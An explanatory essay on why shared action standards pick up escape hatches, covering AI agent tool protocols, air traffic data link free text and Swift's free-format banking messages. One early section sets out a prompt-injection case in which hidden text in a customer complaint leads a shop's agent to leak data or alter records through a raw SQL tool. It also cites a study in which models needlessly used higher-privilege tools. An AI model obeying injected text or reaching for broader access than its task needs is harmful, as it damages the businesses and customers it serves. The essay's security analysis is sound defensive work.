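# Why shared action standards accumulate general-purpose escape hatches

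## What a shared action standard is and what counts as an escape hatch

A shared action standard is a published list of operations, with their parameters, that many independent parties agree to send and accept. Air traffic controllers and pilots use one to exchange clearances, banks use one for payment messages, and ground stations use one to command drones. AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, now also call outside tools through shared standards. Designers usually want these lists to be specific, so that a receiver can check each message and limit what it does. Many of the lists have nevertheless acquired an escape hatch, which is a part of the standard that lets a sender say or do almost anything, including things the standard never defined.

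### Why parties agree on a list

Suppose that n programs need to act on m systems, and that every system has its own interface. Each pair then needs an adapter, a piece of code that translates one side's requests into the other's, and the parties together write up to n × m of them. With a common list, each caller writes one adapter to the standard and each system writes one from it, which makes n + m. Twenty shopping assistants and fifty shops need up to 1,000 adapters without a standard and 70 with one. The fifty-first shop costs twenty more adapters in the first case and one in the second. (The standard comes out ahead whenever (n − 1)(m − 1) is greater than 1, so two callers and two systems break even.)

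Google's Universal Commerce Protocol is a list of shopping actions for AI agents. In *Under the Hood*, Handa and Gupta (2026) argued that it was needed because businesses were building a separate connection for every place where customers might shop. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* made the same case for a standard way of connecting AI systems to tools and data.

The standard saves work only for the actions on its list. If k pairs of parties need something the standard lacks, they write k private adapters, and the total becomes n + m + k. With an escape hatch, they don't need a separate connection, but each pair must still agree privately on what the hatch carries. Some of the old n × m work therefore comes back, inside messages that look standard from outside.

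### Why a narrow list is easier to secure

A narrow action is an operation whose possible effects a reader can list from its definition and parameters before it runs. The security case for narrow actions is older than most shared action standards. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published by Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, set out eight design principles. One was least privilege, under which every program and user should hold only the privileges the job requires. Its main benefit, they wrote, is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens the search when something goes wrong, because fewer programs could have misused a given privilege. They described a structure that suits the principle, the "protected subsystem", which is a bundle of programs and data that outsiders can reach only by calling specified entry points. A shared action standard gives the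 systems of many organisations the same entry points.

A second argument concerns the choice of language. In *The Rule of Least Power*, written for the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets the Web's technical standards, Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn (2006) advised people who publish on the Web to use the least powerful language that suits the purpose. Their scale runs from plain description, such as HTML, to Turing-complete languages, which can express any computation that a computer can perform. Because of that power, a reader typically cannot tell what a program will do without running it. SQL, the usual language for querying and changing databases, appears twice on the scale because some versions are nearly Turing-complete and more powerful ones are fully so. Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn added that less powerful languages are usually easier to secure.

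People disagree about how far the rule reaches. In a message headed *The Rule of Least Power*, a participant in the OpenDocument file format committee cited it against a general-purpose mechanism for putting foreign content into documents. Jirka Kosek replied that the W3C text does not discourage general extension mechanisms. Mendelsohn (2012) later took a similarly modest view of the rule, treating it as a trade-off to weigh when publishing information on the Web rather than a broad law of design. Citing the rule therefore cannot settle an argument about action standards. But the reason behind it still applies, since general programs are hard to analyze in advance whether they arrive as web pages or as commands.

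### A refund and a database query

An online shop that lets an AI agent handle complaints could give it either of two operations. One is refund(order_id, amount), whose schema (the machine-readable description of an operation and its parameters) requires a ten-digit order number and an amount of at most 100 dollars. The other is execute(sql), which takes a string and runs it against the shop's database.

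Vendors offer both narrow and general-purpose tools. PayPal offers agents a tool for refunding captured payments, and Stripe lists creating a refund as a separate action. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, by contrast, describes execute_sql, which accepts any valid SQL, including statements that restructure tables or change permissions. It also accepts several statements in a row, separated by semicolons.

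A checker is any program or person that inspects a message before the receiver acts on it. Given a request to refund 60 dollars on order 4471120093, a checker can tell that a receiver following the definition will either send 60 dollars to whoever paid for that order or refuse. With access to the order records, the checker can also confirm that the customer paid at least 60 dollars and has not already had a refund.

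With execute(sql), the checker gets a string, which it can parse, and some statements are simple enough to understand. But an update changes every row that meets its condition, and the number of rows depends on the data at that moment. A trigger, a routine that the database runs whenever a table changes, can alter other tables that the statement never mentions. The checker also has no amount to cap. A shop could filter out statements that look dangerous, but Saltzer and Schroeder warned against this approach under the heading of fail-safe defaults, because a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow access that should be refused, and nobody notices in normal use.

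Now suppose a complaint contains hidden text instructing the agent to do something else. This is prompt injection, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) analyses as untrusted content borrowing the authority of the person the agent acts for. An agent with only the refund tool can pay out up to 100 dollars on any order whose number it has, including orders the attacker placed. An agent with execute(sql) can copy customers' addresses into its reply, mark unpaid orders as paid, or delete the order history, limited only by the permissions of its database account.

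The refund tool still needs other safeguards, because a cap on each message does not limit the total, and 500 refunds of 100 dollars would cost the shop 50,000 dollars. Surapani and colleagues list aggregation bounds, which limit what separately permitted actions add up to, among the main unresolved gaps in authorisation for agents.

An operator who gives agents both narrow and general tools should expect some of them to use a general tool when a narrow one would have served, even when nobody is attacking them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, and any of the six could do the task. Six models needlessly used a higher-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios, while three did so in less than 10%. Needless use increased when the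 narrow tools failed for temporary reasons, such as connection errors. Under those conditions GPT-5.2, one of the models with a low rate, went straight to a higher-privilege tool in 5 scenarios, but moved to one after trying one narrow tool in 13 and after trying two in 35. These results come from a simulation with models from early 2026, and newer models may do better.

### A test of narrowness

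The comparison gives a test for any message in any standard, which is whether a reader can list the message's effects from the schema alone. "Effects" here means direct changes and disclosures at the receiving system, so it doesn't include what the customer does with the refund.

E(m) is the set of effects that a message m could have at a receiver that follows the standard. For a refund of amount a on order o, E(m) contains only a payment of a to the payer of o and a refusal. For execute(s), the schema establishes only that s is a string. The effects depend on what s means in another language and on the receiver's tables, triggers and permissions. "Anything the database account may do" is also a list, but its limits come from one receiver's configuration, so a reader of the standard cannot know them.

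A narrow tool can still do serious harm, but its risks are easier to judge in advance. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of a tool that transfers cryptocurrency, which is dangerous in a clear enough way that an operator can decide beforehand whether to allow it. A web browser is harder to govern because an agent can use it to fetch both necessary files and malware. Stein used a language model to sort 177,436 published agent tools by whether they open a constrained environment, such as one company's interface, or an unconstrained one, such as the open web. General-purpose tools' share of downloads rose from 41% to 50% between November 2024 and February 2026. Human experts agreed with the model's labels only 72% of the time, so judging generality by eye is unreliable. The schema test is more definite, but it also leaves hard cases.

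A standard can grow and still pass the test. If the shop's list gains cancel_order(order_id) and then change_delivery_date(order_id, date), a reviewer reads each entry and adds its effects to those already known. Two hundred operations like these would be tiring to review, but the standard would still be narrow. Adding execute(sql) to a list of two would make the standard fail at once, because that single entry brings in the effects of every database operation that anyone might later have proposed. The number of operations is therefore a poor measure of how broad a standard is.

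A parameter can also make a tool general-purpose. Google's *Tools*, documentation for a toolkit that connects agents to databases, recommends tools in which the developer writes the SQL beforehand and the agent only fills in values, such as an airline code and a flight number. Numeric values can have a maximum. The toolkit also has template parameters, which it inserts into the text of the SQL statement before running it. The documentation warns that these create a risk of SQL injection, in which a supplied value changes the meaning of the command, and advises developers to restrict them to a fixed set of allowed values. One tool can therefore count as an escape hatch while another with the same name and number of parameters does not.

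### The forms an escape hatch takes

Escape hatches come in four forms, and a single standard may contain several of them.

A vendor extension is an operation or field that one vendor adds in a place the standard sets aside or tolerates. Vendors often mark their extensions with a namespace, a reserved prefix that shows who defined them. The prefix is frequently a reversed domain name, as in com.example.gift_wrap. If the vendor publishes a precise schema, a reader can use it to list the extension's effects, but the standard alone gives the reader only a slot and a name.

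Some standards include a passthrough command, which carries a command in another language, unexamined, to the system behind the interface. A building-control standard might define set_temperature and open_vent, and then send_to_device(bytes) for everything else. The checker can confirm that a send_to_device message is valid, but it can't interpret the bytes inside.

A raw query endpoint, such as the execute(sql) tool, accepts a query or program written by the caller in place of named parameters. When a gateway merely forwards the query to a database, the endpoint can also be called a passthrough command, and either name is fine. Callers like these endpoints because they can ask questions the designer did not foresee.

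The free-text field, a part of a message whose meaning is left to the human or machine reading it, looks the most harmless. If a refund action includes a note, as in `refund(order_id, amount, note)`, the schema can limit the note's length but not its meaning. The note has little effect if a bookkeeper files it. But an AI agent that reads it and can act may treat it as an instruction, and the effects then depend on every tool the agent has. The field can therefore become an escape hatch without any change to the standard, because a different kind of reader now receives it.

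A lowest common denominator, meaning a standard reduced to what all its implementers already support, is a cause of escape hatches, not a fifth form of them. Suppose three payment companies draw up a common list of actions. All three can refund an order in full, two can refund part of it, and one can issue store credit. If they standardise only what they share, the list contains just the full refund and passes the test easily. A merchant who wants to issue store credit then has no standard way to do it, and the quickest remedy is a slot for private fields. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that shared machinery tends to stay small because satisfying every user is harder than satisfying one or a few. Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn observed that clumsy patches around a language that is too limited add their own complexity.

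Designers can reduce this pressure with optional operations and capability negotiation, in which two parties establish which optional features both support. One company can then offer store credit as a narrow action. A conformance test, a published test that an implementation must pass to claim that it follows the standard, can cover this optional action but not the private contents of an escape hatch, because the standard does not define correct behaviour for them.

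### When something else limits the hatch

An escape hatch can be useful, and it can be safe if some other barrier confines it. Google considers tools that run arbitrary SQL typically safe only with a developer in the loop, such as during prototyping or debugging, and highly dangerous in production. The barrier in the first case is the developer, but it can also be a permission or a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can't affect anything outside it.

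Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes two tools for its database service, execute_sql and execute_sql_readonly, which take exactly the same input fields. The read-only tool accepts only statements that read data, and it runs them with the privileges of the logged-in database user. Its definition therefore rules out changes to the data, but what it can disclose depends on that user's privileges. The tool is nearly harmless if the user can see only a table of product names, but it is a serious risk to confidentiality if the user can see everything.

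A sandbox or a restricted account protects only one installation. Each operator has to build, configure and maintain it, and a caller cannot tell from the standard whether the operator has done so. A rule that refuses refunds above 100 dollars, by contrast, has to be written only once and works for every system that accepts the standard refund message. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that breaks one needs a careful review to make sure that someone has dealt with the trouble or that it does not matter. An escape hatch needs the same review at every receiver that accepts it.

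## Air traffic control messages: fixed clearances and free text

Controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC) lets air traffic controllers and pilots exchange short written messages instead of speaking by radio. Most of the standard consists of narrow actions, such as an instruction to climb to a stated altitude. It also has elements that hold any text the sender types, similar to the free-format messages banks use. CPDLC is therefore a good case for studying whether rules and training can limit the use of an escape hatch that the format allows.

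Data link supplements voice. A spoken reply usually takes seconds and a data link reply can take minutes, so controllers reserve data link for messages that can wait, according to SKYbrary's *Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference. Using data link keeps the radio frequency quieter and reduces mishearings. The two main versions of CPDLC are FANS 1/A, used over the oceans and in the domestic United States, and ATN B1, used in Europe.

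### How a message is built

A message contains up to five elements. Each standard element has a number, fixed wording and, usually, parameters of a set type, such as an altitude, a position or a radio frequency. Uplink elements (UM) go from the ground to the aircraft, and downlink elements (DM) go the other way. Every uplink element has a response type, which determines how the crew may answer. The examples below come from *Chapter 14. Data Link Communications*, part of the rules for US controllers from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control.

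| Uplink element | Parameters | Crew's answer |
|---|---|---|
| UM20, climb to and maintain | altitude | WILCO or UNABLE |
| UM79, cleared to a position via a route | position, route | WILCO or UNABLE |
| UM117, contact | unit name, frequency | WILCO or UNABLE |
| UM135, confirm assigned altitude | none | a report of the altitude |
| UM169, free text | any text | ROGER |

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, defines the exact meanings of the answers in *Annex 10 — Aeronautical Telecommunications*. WILCO, short for "will comply", means the crew understands the message and will do what it asks. UNABLE is a refusal. ROGER means only that the crew has received the message. One answer covers the whole message, so a crew that can follow only four of five elements must refuse all five.

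### One clearance, from controller to cockpit

Suppose a controller wants an airliner to fly to OTT, a point on its current route, by way of two other points. The controller selects UM79 and fills in the position and the route. The position in UM79 must be on the aircraft's current route, so software can check that requirement before the message is sent.

L3Harris' *Pilot Handbook U.S. Domestic Controller/Pilot Datalink Communication (CPDLC) Operations* (2026), published on the website of an FAA data link contractor, describes the next steps. The ground system starts a timer when it sends the message and notifies the controller if no answer arrives in time. The timer runs longer if the crew has to load a route. Each pilot reads the message silently, and then the two agree on what it means. On suitably equipped aircraft, they press a LOAD prompt, which copies the route into the flight management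 system (FMS), the computer that holds the planned route. The FMS may fail to load the route, load only part of it, or show a gap between two points. If the crew cannot resolve the problem, they answer UNABLE and sort it out by voice. Otherwise they review the loaded route, activate it and send WILCO.

Ground software can then update its own copy of the flight plan and check whether the aircraft follows it, as ICAO's *Global Operational Data Link (GOLD) Manual* (2016) explains. If the controller later asks the crew to confirm the assigned route, the FMS can supply the answer, so nobody has to retype it.

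None of this shows that the controller chose the right clearance or that the pilots understood it. The aviation news outlet AIN (2026) reported in May that guidance from Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic organisation, warned crews not to confuse two standard elements, "cleared to" a point via several others and "proceed direct to" a single point. Eurocontrol also urged crews to use the load function, which takes all the intermediate points from the message even if the pilot has read it quickly.

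UM79 is narrow by the schema test, because an aircraft whose crew follows the standard either takes the stated route or stays on its old one.

### What free text does to the automation

A free-text element fails that test, but FANS 1/A limits it by allowing the crew to answer only with ROGER. That reply confirms only that the crew has read the message, so it doesn't commit them to follow a typed instruction to climb or answer a yes-or-no question.

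That limit doesn't apply when free text shares a message with a standard instruction. ICAO ranks the response types, and a message with several elements takes the highest-ranking type among them. The WILCO or UNABLE type ranks highest, so a pilot who answers WILCO to an instruction also answers WILCO to the free text sent with it.

Boeing's *Inappropriate use of free text* (2015), a paper for a meeting of FANS specialists in Santiago, gives an example from a real message log. The uplink had three elements. The first was free text giving the word AT and the name of a point. The second was a standard CONTACT instruction with a control centre and a frequency, 124.550 MHz. The third was a standard instruction to set the transponder, the device that identifies the aircraft to radar, to code 3135. Pilots would have read this as an instruction to contact the centre on reaching the point, because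 it looked almost the same as a predefined conditional instruction and called for the same answer. But the aircraft's software received an unconditional CONTACT instruction preceded by free text.

Some aircraft monitor conditional clearances. They mark on the map where the crew should act, alert the crew when the moment comes, and check for action taken too early. They do none of this when the condition is typed as free text, and a crew that has come to rely on the alert may miss the instruction. Some of these aircraft also load the clearance data into their other systems. If the condition is in free text, they load the data as soon as the crew accepts the message instead of waiting until the condition is met. Boeing thought that loading a radio frequency early would probably do no harm. Loading an altitude early could lead the aircraft to climb too soon.

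Conditional climb clearances are risky even in standard wording. ICAO's manual links conditional clearances to many operational errors and warns that crews can miss the opening "at". It advises controllers to first tell crews to maintain their present level. Typing the condition as free text removes the software's protection from a kind of clearance that needs it more than most.

Pilots' free text caused trouble too. Some control units ask crews to confirm their assigned route, then compare the answer with the route on file. A proper answer contains the route stored in the FMS. One crew instead typed "ROUTE IS CORRECT", which Boeing said conveys no information. Others typed a few waypoints, which the controller would have to check by hand. In all these cases the screens looked normal, so neither side had much reason to notice that a check was missing.

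### Why controllers type anyway

The correct element existed in Boeing's CONTACT example, so a gap in the standard cannot explain every misuse. *Reduction in the Use of Free-Text Messages* (2018), a working paper for an ICAO meeting in Durban, attributes the use of free text mainly to preformatted messages that were missing or that controllers could not easily find when needed. The paper is by ASECNA, which runs air traffic services for a group of mostly West and Central African states.

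ASECNA collected the phrases that controllers at Dakar, Accra and Sal (in Cape Verde) often typed, and the lists show both causes. All six of Accra's entries, among them UNABLE, STANDBY and ROGER, duplicate standard elements. So do Sal's requests for position reports and clearances to deviate from the route. Controllers at Dakar and Sal also typed requests for one aircraft to relay a message to another, and neither the FAA's domestic list nor the European one has an element for that. ASECNA gave no counts, so the lists don't show which cause mattered more. A standard element may also be missing only from a particular screen, because ICAO lets each authority choose which elements to support.

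A single missing value can lead air traffic services to work around a standard message. In the FANS 1/A message set, the CONTACT instruction has a field for the type of unit the crew should call, but the permitted values don't include RADIO, the usual designation for an aeronautical radio station. ICAO's manual describes two workarounds. Some air traffic services enter CENTER, which keeps the message standard but makes the unit type slightly wrong. Others type the whole instruction as free text, which gives the right name but loses the automation.

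It is easier to reveal a good preformatted message that is hidden from controllers than to add one that was left out. In *CPDLC Free Text Messages* (2019), South Africa's air traffic service, ATNS, expected its controllers to type less because its new ground system offered more preformatted messages than the old one. That is plausible, but ATNS published no before-and-after figures.

### A year of messages at Tallinn

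The best numbers come from a study at Tallinn University of Technology, *Analysing the Actual Use of Controller–Pilot Data Link Communications* (2023). Its authors put a cheap radio receiver and a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, close to the control tower at Tallinn airport (code EETN). They recorded data link traffic from 15 July 2020 to 14 July 2021 and sorted it with scripts. Most of more than 4.7 million captured messages only set up or maintained connections. What remained, after the authors also set aside the CPDLC messages that manage a connection, was this:

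| Direction | Standard messages | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Ground to aircraft | 6,357 instructions | 9,991 |
| Aircraft to ground | 4,626 WILCO and 225 others | 74 |

Free text thus made up 61% of the uplink and 1.5% of the downlink. The vast majority of the free-text uplinks were administrative notices about the state of the connection, with fixed wording such as "current ATC unit", "use voice" and "Controller terminated CPDLC". The high uplink figure is therefore little evidence that controllers had abandoned the standard list or were improvising clearances.

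The study found 12 useful free-text uplinks, and eight valuable operational ones for which a predefined message existed. Together they come to at most 20 messages in a year, or 0.2% of the free text. The eight are the closest match to the misuse that worried Boeing, and there were 6,357 standard instructions in the same period. The most common of those were transponder codes (2,365), direct routings (1,534) and changes of radio frequency (1,221).

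The study covers one small airport during the pandemic, in airspace where controllers and pilots could talk by radio. Its results cannot be used to estimate how often controllers type clearances over the South Atlantic, where ASECNA's lists came from. But it shows that the share of messages using a free-text field is a poor measure of misuse, because a field used thousands of times for the same few notices may do little harm.

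### The rules on free text

ICAO's Annex 10 requires that controllers and pilots be able to exchange free text, but they should avoid using it. They must use a standard element whenever one expresses what they mean. ICAO accepts that free text may be needed in emergencies and unusual situations, particularly when voice communication has failed.

An aviation authority may approve a free-text message to fill a gap in the standard list. It must consult the operators and other authorities concerned, define the message's format, purpose and permitted crew responses, and then publish it. The approved message has most of the features of a standard element, but lacks typed parameters that software can read.

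Under ICAO's manual, controllers should also use free text only when it does not change the volume of protected airspace, the space they keep clear around an aircraft's cleared path. They should not use it to imitate an instruction that calls for a WILCO, unless they combine it with a standard element that also calls for one. That exception seems to allow messages built like the one in Boeing's log. A year earlier, Boeing had asked for a plainer rule, that controllers never use free text to add a condition to a clearance.

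The FAA is stricter in domestic airspace, where controllers must not use free text for control instructions or for messages that need an acknowledgement from the aircraft. Crews must still answer every advisory with ROGER, so the FAA presumably means an acknowledgement that commits the crew to something. The ground system rejects free text from pilots without showing it to the controller, unless it is part of an emergency message, where it may be the only way to explain a problem if the radio has failed.

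The FAA's wording is softer for oceanic airspace. In the oceanic part of *Chapter 14. Data Link Communications*, the FAA asks controllers to prefer the standard set "to the extent possible". Beyond the range of ordinary VHF radio, CPDLC is the primary means of communication and voice is the backup, so a controller who lacks the right element has a stronger reason to type free text. The oceanic set is also much larger, and includes clearances for climbs that begin at a stated time or position and many more requests for reports.

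The European version, ATN B1, has fewer standard actions but no less free text. *CS ACNS.B.DLS.B1.070 CPDLC uplink messages* (2022), a certification rule from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), requires aircraft to display 61 uplink elements, four of which are free text. Aircraft must also be able to send 22 downlink elements, one of which is free text. ICAO states the ROGER-only limit for FANS 1/A alone, so it may not apply to the European elements. ATN B1 has no "expect" messages, no climbs that start at a later time or place, and few requests for reports. A European controller who wants a delayed climb can usually give the instruction by radio.

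### What later message sets added

Standards bodies have also reduced the need for free text by adding standard messages. ICAO's 2016 manual has numbered elements for specific notices, such as one saying that the data link will transfer to another unit at a stated time. Some additions standardize only the wording. The FAA's oceanic list gives three set replies about what an aircraft can or cannot accept, all numbered 67, which is the pilot's free-text element in Boeing's logs. Pilots now use the same phrases, but a computer on the ground must still parse each reply as a string.

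The FAA is extending its domestic message set through an upgrade called Full Services. Controllers at the upgraded centres can tell an aircraft to proceed directly to a point once it reaches a stated position or altitude, put it in a holding pattern, and answer a pilot's request to fly around bad weather. These actions are narrow, and two include the kind of "at" condition that the controller in Boeing's log typed.

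The same upgrade will give controllers free-text advisories. In August 2026, L3Harris' *Data Comm Program Monthly Operators Newsletter* (2026) still listed them as upcoming, together with the new clearances. The FAA is adding several missing clearances to the fixed list and expanding the free-text escape hatch in the same programme.

### Whether procedure and training are enough

Rules alone have had mixed success in limiting free text. According to Boeing, the aviation community had long discouraged inappropriate free text by 2015, but controllers and pilots still sent it. ASECNA was still collecting examples in 2018, and ATNS was still asking colleagues to type less in 2019. People were typing "unable" by hand even though a standard UNABLE message was available, which suggests that telling them to avoid free text had not changed much.

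Free text nevertheless seems well contained at Tallinn, and probably in US domestic airspace, because software, supervision and radio support the rules. Software enforces the strictest limit, the FAA's block on pilots' free text, so the limit doesn't depend on pilots remembering it. The authorities train and supervise a fairly small group of controllers, and anyone with the message logs can find a typed clearance afterwards. Radio matters at least as much, because a controller who needs to say something unusual can speak, hear the pilot repeat it and correct a mistake within seconds, so the awkward cases go by radio instead of the data link.

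The case that free text is contained is weaker over the ocean, where radio is poorer and the rules are looser. Operators there complained about free text, but none of them published a rate. A count like Tallinn's from an oceanic centre, separating fixed notices from typed instructions, would resolve much of the uncertainty. In the United States, the new advisories will increase the reliance on procedure. Controllers will have a box that accepts any text, and compliance with the rule against typing control instructions into it will depend mainly on their training.

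## Interbank messages on Swift: proprietary and free-format types

Aviation authorities each set their own rules on free text for the controllers they oversee, but banks that exchange messages over Swift deal with a single network operator. Swift is a member-owned cooperative that holds no funds. Swift's *Global financial community completes switch to ISO 20022* reports that it reaches more than 11,500 institutions in over 200 countries and territories. Swift checks messages in transit, rejects those that break its format rules, and sets the dates when old message types stop working. If central control can keep a shared action standard narrow, it should do so here.

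### Numbered types and what the network checks

Swift's older messages are labeled MT, for "message type", and a three-digit number. The first digit gives the category, such as 1 for customer payments, 2 for transfers between banks and 5 for securities. The website of ISO 20022, the newer standard that is replacing many MT messages, lists 55 types in the securities category. They include an order to buy or sell (MT 502) and an instruction to receive securities against payment (MT 541). Most types serve one business purpose and have their own fields.

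The last few numbers in a category serve more general purposes. Banks use MT 592 to request a cancellation, MT 595 to ask a question and MT 596 to answer one. MT 598 is the "proprietary message" and MT 599 the "free format message". Other categories use the same endings, so bankers write MT n98 and MT n99, where n stands for the category digit. For example, the free-format message for customer payments is MT 199.

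The network enforces only some of the rules for MT messages. Swift's *CBPR+ User Handbook* (2022) distinguishes network validation rules, which the network checks, from usage rules, which it does not. If a message breaks a validation rule, the network returns a negative acknowledgement (NAK) instead of delivering the message. If it breaks only a usage rule, the network still delivers it, and the receiver has to spot the problem.

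### An envelope and a blank page

The MT n98 carries another message inside it. According to Oracle's *MTn98 Proprietary Message*, a page from a banking software manual, it lets banks define their own format when no other message type is available or applicable. They may use it only after the sender and receiver have arranged to do so. It has three mandatory fields, and ISO 20022's *MTN98* gives the format of the second.

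| Field | What it holds | What the network can check |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | the sender's reference | that it is present and has at most 16 characters |
| 12 | the type number of the message inside | that it is present and has exactly three digits |
| 77E | the message inside | that it is present and is acceptable as text |

Suppose two banks agree that in an MT 298 the number 451 means "hold this payment until the stated time". They also agree that the first line of field 77E gives the payment's reference and the second gives the time. If the sending bank's software reverses the lines, the network still delivers the message, because it contains a reference, a three-digit number and some text. Only the receiver can catch the mistake, because the meaning of 451 exists only in the agreement between the two banks. Another pair of banks could use 451 for something else.

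If that agreement is precise, the message is a narrow action for the two banks, who can list its effects, but a passthrough command for anyone who has only the standard.

Swift itself can also assign the number in field 12, for a message that members want to use before it goes into service. Used this way, the envelope helps add new types to the fixed list of messages.

The MT n99 is a free-text message for anything that has no message type of its own.

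### What banks put in free-format messages

In 2023 Swift asked the governing bodies of ISO 20022 to approve a new message for general correspondence. Swift's *Business Justification for the Development of New ISO 20022 Financial Repository Items* put MT 199 and MT 299 traffic at about 200 million messages a month and estimated that less than 2% of them were correspondence such as notices of currency holidays, changes of address or system failures.

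Much of the rest was routine business, to judge from the replacements that Swift has lined up. This table combines Swift's *CBPR+ roadmap beyond November 2025* (2026) with Swift's *ISO 20022*, a page of questions and answers about investigations:

| What banks used the MT 199 for | ISO 20022 replacement |
|---|---|
| Investigating a payment | camt.110, camt.111 |
| Cancelling a payment or a request to make one | camt.055, camt.056, camt.029 |
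| Exchanging updates with Swift's payment tracker | trck.001, trck.002, trck.003, trck.005 |
| Notices and other correspondence | admi.024 |

Ten defined messages are thus meant to replace a single free-format one. Free text is a surprising choice for tracker updates, because the tracker is a computer system that follows a payment from bank to bank. It can use the updates only if their text follows a fixed layout, so part of this free-format traffic was structured data without its own message type.

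In BNY's *ISO 20022 Webcast* (2024), a speaker from the US bank said that the industry sometimes used these messages to return payments and, in some cases, to send payment instructions. Instructions sent this way bypass all the network's checks on the fields of a proper payment message.

A gap in the standard better explains why banks used the MT n99 for tracker updates than why they used it for investigations. For investigations, they already had the MT n95 for queries and the MT n96 for answers. Similarly, some controllers typed replies that already existed as standard elements.

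### How CBPR+ narrows the new standard

ISO 20022 messages use XML, which puts a labelled tag around each piece of data. Their names begin with a code for the business area, such as pacs for payments between banks, camt for cash management or admi for administration. The financial community chose the standard for cross-border payments in 2018. Banks could use either the old or the new format from March 2023 until 22 November 2025, when ISO 20022 became compulsory for payment instructions. Immediately after the switch, Swift observed that 97% of instructions used the new format, and it converted the rest automatically.

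The full standard serves many kinds of business, so its messages permit more than cross-border payments need. A working group called Cross-Border Payments and Reporting Plus (CBPR+) writes usage guidelines that restrict each message. The November 2025 release contained 31 of them. One is *CBPRPlus-pacs.009.001.08_COV_FinancialInstitutionCreditTransfer* (2024), which covers a transfer that one bank makes to another to fund a customer's payment. The base message can hold any number of transactions, but CBPR+ allows only one. CBPR+ also deletes many optional elements and makes others mandatory.

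The guidelines still divide rules by whether the network checks them. In the pacs.009 guideline, the sender in the message's header must match the instructing bank in its body, unless the message is a copy. The network can reject a message that breaks this rule. Another rule, which forbids giving a bank's name and address alongside its identifier code, is a "textual rule" that the network does not validate.

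ISO 20022 also has an escape hatch, the Supplementary Data element, for information that the structured elements cannot capture. It consists of an envelope for the information and an optional note of where that information belongs. The base pacs.009 message accepts any number of these elements, both for the whole message and for each transaction.

CBPR+ does not allow cross-border payments of this kind to use the envelope. The guideline removes the message-level element, and its index of deletions appears to include the transaction-level one too. The other 30 guidelines may differ, but this one covers a message that moves money, where an undefined envelope could do the most harm. CBPR+ still permits free text in the unstructured remittance information, where a payer can explain what the money is for.

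Outside CBPR+, a community can register the extensions it puts in the supplementary data element, which lets outsiders look up what they mean. ISO 20022's *Catalogue of Supplementary Data* lists four requests. The only published one dates from 2020 and concerns exemptions from customer authentication under European payment law. The registrar has approved one from the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation, and two are pending, including one from Brazil's central bank. The catalogue omits private uses that nobody submitted, so its four entries are weak evidence that the element is rarely used.

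### Moving investigations out of free text

A bank opens an investigation when a payment goes wrong, for example when the money has not arrived. ISO 20022 once had separate messages for several such problems. Swift's *Maintenance Change Requests for the Update of ISO 20022 Financial Repository Items* records that the experts who evaluate payment messages agreed to let most of them lapse. The modern set has one request, camt.110, and one response, camt.111.

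Banks cannot send this pair directly to each other and must use Case Orchestrator, a central service that is part of Swift's Case Management. Swift's *Transforming exceptions and investigations* (2026) explains that the service routes each enquiry and tracks the case by the payment's unique reference. Swift therefore has more control over these messages than it had over an MT 199.

A central service is not much use until the bank at the other end has joined, so Swift designed a translation service for the transition. Suppose bank A has joined and bank B has not. Bank A sends a camt.110, which is a structured message, and the translation service embeds a free-format MT 199 in it. Bank B takes out the MT 199, handles it in its older system, and replies with another MT 199. Bank A can therefore start every investigation in the new format, whoever the receiver is, but it may still get its answer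 as free text.

### Deadlines that moved

In May 2024, BNY's speaker warned clients that the MT 199 and MT 299 would disappear from the network and urged them to move off them by 2025 or 2026. A month later, Swift proposed putting payment instructions first and giving other messages more time. Under its later plan for investigations, every institution would have to be able to receive a camt.110 from November 2026, with an MT 199 embedded if necessary. From November 2027, every institution would have to send and answer investigations in the new format and could no longer embed an MT 199.

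Swift also wanted all payment cancellations to go through a central service from November 2026. Its *ISO 20022 in bytes for payments* reports that Swift postponed this requirement by a year after feedback from members. That left the camt.110 as the only new requirement for investigations in November 2026.

Banks were supposed to stop sending postal addresses as unstructured lines of text in November 2026. Many were not ready, so on 27 August Swift deferred all the payments changes planned for that month. In April, about 61% of payments still had unstructured addresses, according to *Swift delays ISO 20022 structured address deadline*, an account by the payments consultancy RedCompass Labs. Swift had earlier said it was committed to the November date.

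Swift said it would phase in the other payments changes separately and promised an update on addresses by December. The duty to receive a camt.110 therefore probably did not begin in November 2026. Banks that had joined Case Management could use the new messages anyway. In May, Swift reported that half of the large institutions it was targeting were already live or scheduled to go live by November.

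The full switch for investigations and cancellations is due in November 2027. RedCompass Labs expected that year's release to go ahead but noted that Swift was reviewing its contents, so this date could move too.

### Which types the network will reject

Swift's roadmap distinguishes "removed" message types, which the network rejects, from "retired" ones, which it still delivers although members should no longer use them for the purpose in question.

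In November 2027 Swift plans to remove the formatted queries, answers and cancellation requests for payments, such as the MT 195, MT 196 and MT 192. It will retire the proprietary MT n98 and the free-format MT n99 only for investigations. Swift says free-format messages will remain available, but banks should not use them for investigations.

The network will thus block the more specific types and leave the general ones open. Swift can reject every MT 195 by its number, but MT 199s about investigations share a number with all other MT 199s and can be identified only by their text. To block them, Swift would have to read the text or reject every MT 199, including the notices and tracker updates that banks still send that way.

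If a bank is slow to adapt, its old query form could then fail while an MT 199 gets through, which would encourage the habit Swift wants to end. Swift's plan reduces this risk by automatically enabling all eligible banks for the new messages, so they should at least be able to use them.

### A free-format message in the new standard

General correspondence has its own replacement, admi.024 (Notification of Correspondence). According to Oracle's *Generic Wires ISO Notification Of Correspondence Common Input and View Screen Detailed*, a user enters the sending and receiving institutions, a type code from a list, and a narrative. The software adds an identifier for the notice and a description of the code.

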